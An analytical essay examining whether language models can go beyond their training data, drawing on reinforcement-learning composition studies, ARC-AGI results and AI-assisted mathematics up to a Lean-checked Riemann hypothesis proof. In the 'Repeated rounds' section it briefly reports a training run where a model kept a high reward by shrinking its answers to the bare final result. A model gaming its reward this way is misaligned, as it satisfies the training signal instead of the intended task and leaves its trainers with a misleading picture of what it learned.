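*Composition-RL* (2026) supports the claim that skills carry over to longer combinations, with limits. The researchers joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next, then trained models on joined pairs and tested them on chains of three. Average accuracy was 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and 78% for one with 30 billion, compared with 40% and 58% after training on unjoined problems. These problems were more realistic than Yuan and colleagues' strings, but the tests compared two kinds of training and don't show whether the base models could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

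The tasks a model trains on matter as much as how long it trains. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed when a problem needed two at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on the individual skills may not be enough for a model to combine them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than they had practised with. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and continued to have trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)).

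Ma and Anand found a much smaller gain in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a workshop poster. Models with up to 32 billion weights saw pairs of coloured grids and had to write a program, using a library of 119 basic operations, that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. Models that had learned only single operations from worked examples scored 0% on two-step programs after reinforcement learning. When the worked examples included 250 two-step programs, the models solved 33.6% of two-step problems within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning after supervised training added 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and it left scores on three- and four-step programs flat.

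The worked examples helped only if they required two steps. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally, for instance, does not, because it gives the same result as a half turn, which is a single operation in the library. In one comparison, a model with about 8 billion weights scored 18.3% with examples that required two steps and 0.6% with examples that had such a shortcut.

Ma and Anand's result may differ from Yuan and colleagues' for two reasons. First, Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve pairs given enough attempts, so training on pairs had successes to reward, while a model that scores 0% in 64 attempts produces almost none. Second, Ma and Anand's models had to choose the operations themselves from a set of 119, which gives about 14,000 ordered pairs and 1.7 million ordered triples, although many of these are not valid programs. Reinforcement learning helped least on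 their task, which is closer to discovery.

Longer training may still help where short training doesn't. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL, which runs reinforcement learning for much longer, helped a model solve more letter puzzles, a task its base model did poorly on. In the paper's own experiment, a model trained in stages reached a 100% pass rate on one family of problems. Both results come from narrow tasks, so they don't show how much these methods would help on varied research problems.

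### Repeated rounds

Repeatedly training a model on its own successes can turn a rare behaviour into its usual one. Suppose a model uses a good method in 1% of its attempts and a poor one in the rest, and that the good method succeeds 90% of the time and the poor one 10%. If the model learns to imitate its successful attempts exactly, each round of training multiplies the odds that it uses the good method by nine. The good method's share of attempts rises from 1% to 8%, then to 45% and then to 88%.

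*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a similar shift in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The model solved arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around after 10, so that 9 × 4 = 36 becomes 3, and the numbers were replaced with symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. One version of the model first learned from worked examples that had two to five steps and used either direction at random. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to at least 95% on problems with six to nine steps. Most of the improvement came from matching the direction to the problem.

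Versions trained on only one direction levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and never discovered the other during training. The model was small and the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so this doesn't show that discovery is impossible. It does fit the arithmetic above, since a method that makes up none of the attempts stays at zero when its share is multiplied.

Repeated rounds can also take a model to problems that it could not have solved at the start, if someone arranges the problems by difficulty. Take the model that gets each step right a tenth of the time, and give it 50,000 problems with sixteen attempts at each, the same numbers that Yuan and colleagues used. The middle column of this table assumes that each round of training raises the chance of getting a step right:

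| Stage | Chance per step | Steps in each problem | Expected successes in 800,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the hard problems | 0.1 | 10 | 0.00008 |
| Round 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 8,000 |
| Round 2 | 0.3 | 5 | About 1,900 |
| Round 3 | 0.6 | 10 | About 4,800 |

A model that starts with the ten-step problems will almost certainly never earn a reward, while one that starts with two-step problems has thousands of successes to learn from in every round. The calculation assumes that improvement on short problems carries over to longer ones. Yuan and colleagues' results support this assumption for chains of named functions, but Ma and Anand's are evidence against it for programs the model has to find.

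How the model learns from its successes also matters. Yuan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with repeated fine-tuning, in which the model repeatedly trains on its own correct attempts. After training on the same pairs of functions, the fine-tuned model never got more than 2.6% of the three-function chains right, while the model trained with reinforcement learning reached 27%. Reinforcement learning also learns from failures and updates the model after every small batch, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. My simple picture, in which each round only copies successes, is therefore too optimistic about some methods and incomplete for others.

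Repeated training can also reinforce unwanted behavior. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the average response to a training problem shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to give only the final answer. It still wrote normal solutions to problems outside the training set. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured may have a related cause, since each round of training strengthens the methods that succeed most often, which can make the model less likely to use a rarer method that some problems need.

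### When no attempt earns a reward

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by playing against itself, and Yue and colleagues contrast its steady improvement with the limits they found in language models. They point to the far larger number of possible moves in language and to the strong habits a base model already has. Another difference is that every game of Go has a winner, so even two very weak players produce one success and one failure to learn from. A language model can fail every attempt at a mathematics problem, and training programs often drop such problems from the batch, as Yuan and colleagues' program did.

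Developers can get past this by supplying easier versions, worked solutions or a checker that gives partial credit, all of which use knowledge from outside the model. An unsolved problem has no worked solutions, but it may have easier versions. For example, a conjecture about every dimension has special cases in two and three dimensions, and software can check a formal proof of each one. A new framework for a field seldom comes with simpler cases that a program could mark, and Zahavy's argument about Einstein is strongest there. But in that case his argument is about the lack of a reward, and the experiments on language models don't show that a model couldn't learn from one if somebody could define it.

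## What the ARC-AGI tests have shown about unfamiliar tasks

In the experiments on chains of functions, the model either read which functions to apply or chose them from a fixed library. In the ARC-AGI tests, the solver instead has to find an unknown rule from a few examples or, in the latest version, from playing a game without instructions. Chollet designed the series to distinguish working out a rule from retrieving a stored one, so a system that only interpolates, in his sense, should fail. In six years the best scores have risen from zero to nearly perfect. Either the systems have learned to work out unfamiliar rules, or their training has made the rules familiar.

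### Puzzles with a rule of their own

A puzzle in version 1, which Chollet published in 2019, usually has about three pairs of coloured grids. Each pair is an input and the output that the puzzle's rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input and has two attempts to draw the output with every cell correct.

In a puzzle that Willison reproduces, the solver must join the single blue squares with blue lines and recolor any rectangle that a line crosses, so that it is blue too. In a simplified version, the first input might have a blue square at each end of row 5, a large red rectangle across rows 3 to 6 and a small red one in rows 8 and 9. In the output, a blue line runs along row 5 and the large rectangle is blue. This fits both the actual rule and "turn the largest rectangle blue". In the second pair, the blue squares are at the top and bottom of column 4, and the line between them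 crosses two small rectangles and misses a large one. Only the two small ones turn blue, which rules out the largest-rectangle rule. The test input might have blue squares in a row and in a column, so that two lines cross. Neither example shows crossing lines, but someone who understands the rule can still draw the output.

Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps, each applied to the result of the previous step. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for a version 2 puzzle.

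Chollet intended two features of the design to prevent solvers from relying on stored skill. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't reuse the answer to an earlier one, and ARC Prize hides the puzzles used for official scores, so developers can't train on them. The puzzles require only what young children know, such as that objects hold together and that shapes can be symmetrical.

ARC Prize describes all the version 2 puzzles as solvable by people, meaning that at least two testers solved each one. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), reports that testers averaged 60% on version 2, and that online workers averaged 77% on public version 1 puzzles.

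### The scores since 2020

For four years, making language models larger barely raised their scores on ARC-AGI. Even GPT-4.5, a much bigger model than its predecessors, reached only about 10% on version 1, according to The Decoder. The winning program in the first contest, in 2020, used no language model and solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Scores jumped with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, but o3 then got only 3% on version 2, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Version 3 replaced the puzzles with games, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to come close to a perfect score (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

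| Version | Date | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | Willison |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | Willison |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | Willison |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 with 172 times the computing | 87.5% | Willison |
| 1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Above 96% | Vahdati and colleagues |
| 2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% | *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* |
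| 2 | November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner with limited computing | 24% | Vahdati and colleagues |
| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Vahdati and colleagues |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness that keeps its reasoning | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

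The cost per puzzle also fell. Vahdati and colleagues put it at about $4,500 for o3 on version 1, while Gemini 3 Deep Think scored higher for about $7.

Chollet changed his position when o3 appeared. In a statement recorded by Willison, he wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. He said language models had long had plenty of stored functions but could not recombine them into new programs, and that OpenAI's o series fixed this. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public version 1 puzzles, so part of its score may come from that training.

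### Refinement loops

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the refinement loop as the main advance of 2025. The loop searches for a solution to one puzzle at a time and checks each attempt against the puzzle's example pairs. For the puzzle with the blue squares, a model might first write a program that turns the largest rectangle blue. The program reproduces the first example output but not the second, so the loop returns the mismatch to the model, which tries again. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, raising its version 2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. A program can still pass every example and be wrong on the test input, because a few examples seldom exclude every rule but the intended one.

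A loop can also refine a network's weights. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with 76,000 random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, looking for its shortest description. It solves 20% of the version 1 evaluation puzzles. Its weights contain nothing learned from other puzzles or from text, so it has no stored solutions to retrieve, although its designers built some knowledge of symmetry into the network. This result is good evidence that a neural network can find some rules from a few examples alone, but it doesn't show that language models do so.

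Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a search program that uses no neural network and solves 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles, with about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. When they combined it with NVARC's network, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with the 24% that won NVARC the contest the year before. The two scores come from different hidden puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that search and networks solve partly different puzzles. That would fit Chollet's view that each is good at a different kind of abstraction.

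### Training until the hidden puzzles are familiar

Hidden puzzles can still be much like the public ones, and Chollet and colleagues think this has weakened versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles.

Suppose each rule combines two of 200 basic ideas, such as "find the largest object" and "reflect it". There are 40,000 ordered pairs, so a million generated puzzles would cover each pair about 25 times, and few hidden puzzles would have an unfamiliar rule. If each rule combines three ideas, there are 8 million ordered triples, and a million puzzles would cover only about 12% of them. This may be one reason version 2, with its longer rules, was harder for a time.

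Chollet and colleagues found a sign of such training in Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their prompt showed grids as lists of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning used ARC's own colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. This is strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data, though Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the puzzles helped.

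Results from small models add to the doubt about version 1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data alone, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in version 1 but only about 17% of those in version 2. Vakde, who trained another small network in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. If so, a high score on version 1 requires combining familiar ideas in new ways, though perhaps not very new ones. That takes more than copying an answer, but the hidden puzzles are closer to the training distribution than their secrecy suggests.

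### Games without instructions

ARC Prize responded with version 3, a set of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting, without instructions. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Under its similarity test, two games are probably too similar if one program can play both and is less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Half of the hidden games are "semi-private", meaning that ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. Astra's scores come from the semi-private games.

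The score rewards learning quickly. If the typical person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system gets

(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating people. Taking 20 actions where people take 10 earns 25%, and taking 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

So a system that finished only the first level of every such game, as fast as people, would score 6.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, which means it failed most of the first levels or took several times as many actions as people did. A system could score 62.7%, as Astra did, by finishing every level with 26% more actions than people took, so the score is not the share of games won.

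### Two harnesses

A harness is the software that shows a model each state of the game and passes its move back. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model. It lets the model carry its own notes into the next move but discards its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for Astra to keep the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it becomes too long.

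Astra's score depended heavily on the test harness. On the standard harness, it rose from 17.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 62.7% at the highest, although it was 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the Provider Adapter, it was at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one without reasoning. The weights were the same in both tests, so most of the gap reflects memory. The Provider Adapter is the closer match to the conditions for human testers, who could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

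Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports two objections, that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's harness and that Astra's record scores depend heavily on prompt optimization. The first matters for rankings. The second would be serious if the harness gave the model advice about the games, but the only features ARC Prize describes are retained reasoning and condensed history. Some harnesses do give such help. In one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

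### Fewer actions than people

At its highest setting, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

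The comparison favours Astra in one way, because it counts moves but not reasoning. A model can write thousands of words before each move without lowering its score. People are likely to press a few keys to see what happens, especially when ARC Prize pays them for attending and for each game they finish rather than for saving moves. The comparison would be fairer if ARC Prize also paid them for using fewer actions. Astra was far less efficient in money terms, as its best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while a tester cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

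Astra's efficiency also has two possible explanations. A system that learns new games quickly needs few experiments, but so does one that has played many similar games. Under Chollet's definition, the second system is less intelligent. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns about training on generated lookalike games for this reason. Chollet's forecasts allowed for both explanations. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he told Fast Company that any rapid rise in scores on version 3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a Fast Company passage quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he described the training on generated puzzles as "preemptive brute forcing". He expected the same with version 3, though it would be harder and more expensive.

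Outsiders could tell the explanations apart by checking whether Astra still needs fewer actions than people on new games, built after its training ended and based on ideas that the existing games do not use.

### Does Astra build programs?

ARC Prize examined recordings of Astra's games and found that it wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand. In a game with extendable coloured mechanisms, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is a three-step plan in which 8 and 10 are colour numbers and the last number in each step is a target length. Another note listed which cell to click for each operation. On the standard harness, only these notes carry Astra's conclusions from one move to the next, so its later moves must rely on them for anything the current screen does not show.

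Astra went further when researchers let it run code on a computer. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat, one for the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is close to the program search that Chollet proposed as a remedy, except that the model itself decided what to write and when to revise it.

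Astra may have retrieved each part of its solution, since maze solvers are common in training text. But Chollet distinguishes fetching a stored program from assembling a new one, and no stored program would have had this game's combination of rules. A stronger test would be to change Astra's notes during a game, for example by swapping two of the click positions. If its next moves followed the altered notes, the notes would be functioning as a program. If they did not, the notes might be little more than commentary.

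Results from the harness with a computer aren't comparable to the human results, because the human testers couldn't run code. ARC Prize attributes the harness results to the model and its tools together. As with the search loops, how much credit goes to each matters little for the four-step argument.

### How much of step 1 survives

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on the model as the point when AGI arrived. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but says it is not claiming the model is AGI, in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that they "lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

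Their main reason is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same move in the same state always has the same result, so a player can settle a question about a rule with one well-chosen experiment. Every game also has a goal that at least two testers reached. In research, measurements are noisy, and a question may have no answer or be the wrong one to ask.

Step 1 is now hard to defend in its broadest form. A model that could only return stored programs should not be able to work out the goal and controls of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. The remaining defence is that Astra's training included many similar games, but it would still have had to combine that knowledge in new ways for each hidden game. Step 1 is more plausible for models that answer without extended reasoning. ARC Prize says that such models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026, though Astra's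 96.7% with reasoning switched off makes the boundary between the two kinds of model less clear. Its visible notes may have served as a kind of reasoning.

Chollet and colleagues had already narrowed their claim by January 2026. They wrote that AI could reliably automate tasks when the training text covers the subject well and there is a signal of whether an answer is right, but that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for paradigm-shifting innovation were science fiction. Astra's results fit the first claim fairly well, because finishing a level is a clear signal and the games use simple ideas. They are weak evidence about the second, because ARC Prize deliberately limits the games to ideas that young children have. A player must work out which familiar ideas apply and how they combine, but never has to form a concept that its training data could not express.

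The next version may come closer to testing that. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve AI systems). Case and Danger already refer to ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would be harder to score than a game with a fixed goal, because its designers would have to recognize good answers they had not thought of.

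## What solved open problems in mathematics show

People had already beaten every ARC-AGI game before a model played it, but an open problem in mathematics has no known solution. A model that solves one therefore cannot have copied the answer from its training text. This makes open problems a strong test of step 1, at least where "interpolates" means "retrieves". The solution must be both correct and new, and its novelty has sometimes been harder to establish than its correctness.

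### Answers that were already in print

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some famous and some barely studied. A barely studied problem can look open because nobody has noticed that an old paper solves it. In 2025, OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil announced that one of the company's models had solved ten Erdős problems. According to Exame (2026), he deleted the claim after researchers pointed out that several of the solutions were already in old papers and books. In January 2026, the start-up Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved another Erdős problem with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Some researchers objected that the solution relied on known methods and earlier human work.

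The objection to OpenAI's claim is decisive, because a model that finds a published proof has only retrieved it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, still valued the model's ability to find relevant work in a huge literature. The objection to Harmonic's claim is weaker, because a new combination of known methods is still a new output.

Companies also tend to announce their successes and not their failures. In the blog post *OpenAI, updated* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions, though he did not know how reliable it was. If the rumour is right, the model solved about 2% of the problems, which would be a poor rate for a research assistant, but a model that could only retrieve would have solved none.

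### Famous problems in 2026

The best evidence that models did not retrieve their answers comes from problems so famous that a published answer would almost certainly have been noticed. One was the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. These maps move each point to a new place using only sums and products of its coordinates. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) is undone by the polynomial map that takes (u, v) to (u − v², v). The conjecture held that a polynomial map can always be undone by a polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map's derivatives, is the same non-zero number everywhere.

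On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It is a polynomial map that has a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant but sends two different points to the same place. Several independent mathematicians have verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A computer algebra program can check such an example quickly, so the problem was well suited to searching for candidates and checking them automatically.

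The Riemann hypothesis does not have such a simple check. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. The same function is also a product with one factor for each prime number, so its behaviour determines how the primes are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from zeros at the negative even integers, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½. Mathematicians call this set of points the critical line.

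The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula estimates about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The estimate is 129 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error at any x above a few thousand is less than √x ln x / (8π), which is about 550 at one million.

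In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude made partial progress. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, it tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

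Claude's paper *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* proves that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning not repeated, and lie on the critical line. The previous record was five twelfths. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery derived the two-thirds figure for simple zeros by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The paper removes that assumption using known results about matrices. The proof recombines existing ideas, but if Anthropic's account is right, Claude needed almost no mathematical direction from a person.

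James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself. Even a proof for 100% of the zeros would allow exceptions. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, because squares become ever rarer, yet there are infinitely many squares.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) links to a report of 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. One manuscript concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis which states that all the zeros of the zeta function keep some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Fields medallist Terence Tao called it the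 "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years" and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned the others could contain errors, so those don't count as established theorems until somebody has checked them.

### A proof in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps and a fixed set of axioms, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

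The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the one people care about. A file could define "Riemann hypothesis" to mean 1 = 1 and then prove it without error. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several kernels written in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

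Rubinstein (2026) checked the proof himself at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Six kernels accepted this version as well.

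The theorem also has consequences that need no complex numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that volunteers combined the proof with earlier Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. For every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than

1.781 × n × ln ln n,

where 1.781 is a rounded constant. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878.

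Alpöge's code also proves the generalization of the Riemann hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Rubinstein's checks covered this as well. Maier notes that mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

### Stepanov's method and the chain of theta lifts

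The proof started from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. For example, the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has 8 solutions in arithmetic that wraps around at 5, so that 4 + 3 is 2. When the arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, the number of solutions to equations of this kind is within 2√p of p, which here means within about 4.5 of 5. As in the Riemann hypothesis, the error is limited by a square root.

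Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. The polynomial (x − 2)³, for instance, has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2, which means that it and its first two derivatives are zero there. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros counted with multiplicity, so if it has a zero of multiplicity 5 at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

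A higher multiplicity ℓ gives a better limit, but it also requires a polynomial of higher degree. Leaving out constants, the error that remains is

ℓ + p/ℓ.

For p near 10,000, this is 1,010 at ℓ = 10, 200 at ℓ = 100 and 1,010 again at ℓ = 1,000. The best choice is ℓ = √p, which produces the square root in the theorem.

The method does not transfer directly to ordinary whole numbers, because it detects multiplicity with derivatives and a whole number has no obvious derivative. Alpöge says he and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established tool that converts one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift takes the place of one unit of multiplicity.

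*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge credits Claude with proposing that, for a sum over prime powers up to X, the chain should have √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is one million. Alpöge expected this line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added, "what else could it be?" Stepanov's calculation suggests why both reactions make sense. Replacing p with X in ℓ = √p gives the length immediately, so the number could come from analogy, but the idea of using a chain that grows without limit is more surprising.

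The argument also uses many other tools from across number theory, according to Maier, though nobody yet knows how many of them it needs.

### Who contributed what

The certificate covers the theorem, but the description of who did what comes from Alpöge. He writes that he had planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and had guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October about a determinant related to Stepanov's method and ends with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. If his account is right, the proof took about six weeks and built on a result that another company's AI research had just produced.

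The Lean files do not record who thought of each step. In a footnote reported by Hindustan Times, Alpöge says that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He also works for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before, though he rejects a cynical reading of the timing. Full records of the sessions would be better evidence than his memory.

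Records would not settle how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, because Claude might have found the approach without him. Calegari writes in Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Alpöge has been unusually good at getting new theorems out of AI, and that he cannot tell how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing. Researchers could test this by giving several mathematicians the same model, with no access to the published proof, and asking each to start from the same simplified setting. They could also run the model without a mathematician.

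### What people understand so far

For most of the history of mathematics, checking a proof meant following its reasoning, so people who knew that a theorem was true usually knew why. With the Riemann hypothesis, people can know that the theorem is true without knowing why. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. The version of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no journal had published a complete, readable account by December.

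Alpöge said that a written version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later said the figure was a joke, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports, but acknowledged that the code contains a lot of unnecessary material.

Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Maynard, who was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the Riemann hypothesis (RH) was true. Calegari defended Alpöge. He wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin," and compared the proof to a book taken from a library that holds every possible book.

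The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival attempt at a proof, a manuscript of about 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo says it is incomplete, and Datta reports gaps in it. Calegari doubts it will succeed, partly because of earlier rumours that Masullo had claimed several other major results, but he has never met Masullo and advises readers not to rely much on his own opinion. Masullo had shown the work to other mathematicians months earlier but had not published it, so even if it proves correct, it was probably not in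 Claude's training text.

### A new idea or a long recombination

The proof may be a recombination of known ideas, since two of its ingredients, Stepanov's method and theta lifts, are decades old. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used automatic text analysis to compare five proofs written in Lean, three of them originally found by people. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, about 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%. Zador compares Claude's approach to the chess computer Deep Blue, which won by searching far more moves than a person could. He warns that he is not a mathematician. Some of the breadth may come from unnecessary code, and he could test this by repeating the count on the 76,000-line version.

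Having Lean as a perfect checker explains less of the result than the comparison with Deep Blue suggests. Lean could reject bad steps, but something had to propose good ones often enough for the search to finish, as in the example of the ten-step solution. Alpöge supplied some of that guidance and, by his account, Claude supplied much of the rest.

The proof arguably contains a new idea, because experts had the old ingredients for decades and did not combine them this way. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March 2026 that proving the hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Just before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035. A proof can easily seem like an obvious combination afterwards. But Tao's second option is itself a kind of recombination, so the proof could meet his standard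 without containing a new type of mathematics.

Step 1 is false if it means that a model can only return what is in its training text. Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before this one, and Alpöge says that Claude supplied essential parts of it. Someone could still say that the proof interpolates between known arguments, but many people would have said beforehand that such interpolation could not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

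Step 3 also fails for problems of this kind. Claude is not a base model, and its work with Alpöge combined a trained model with repeated attempts and a reliable checker to solve a problem that had been open for 167 years. Alpöge chose the direction, so the case is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than Claude's August result, though that theorem was much smaller.

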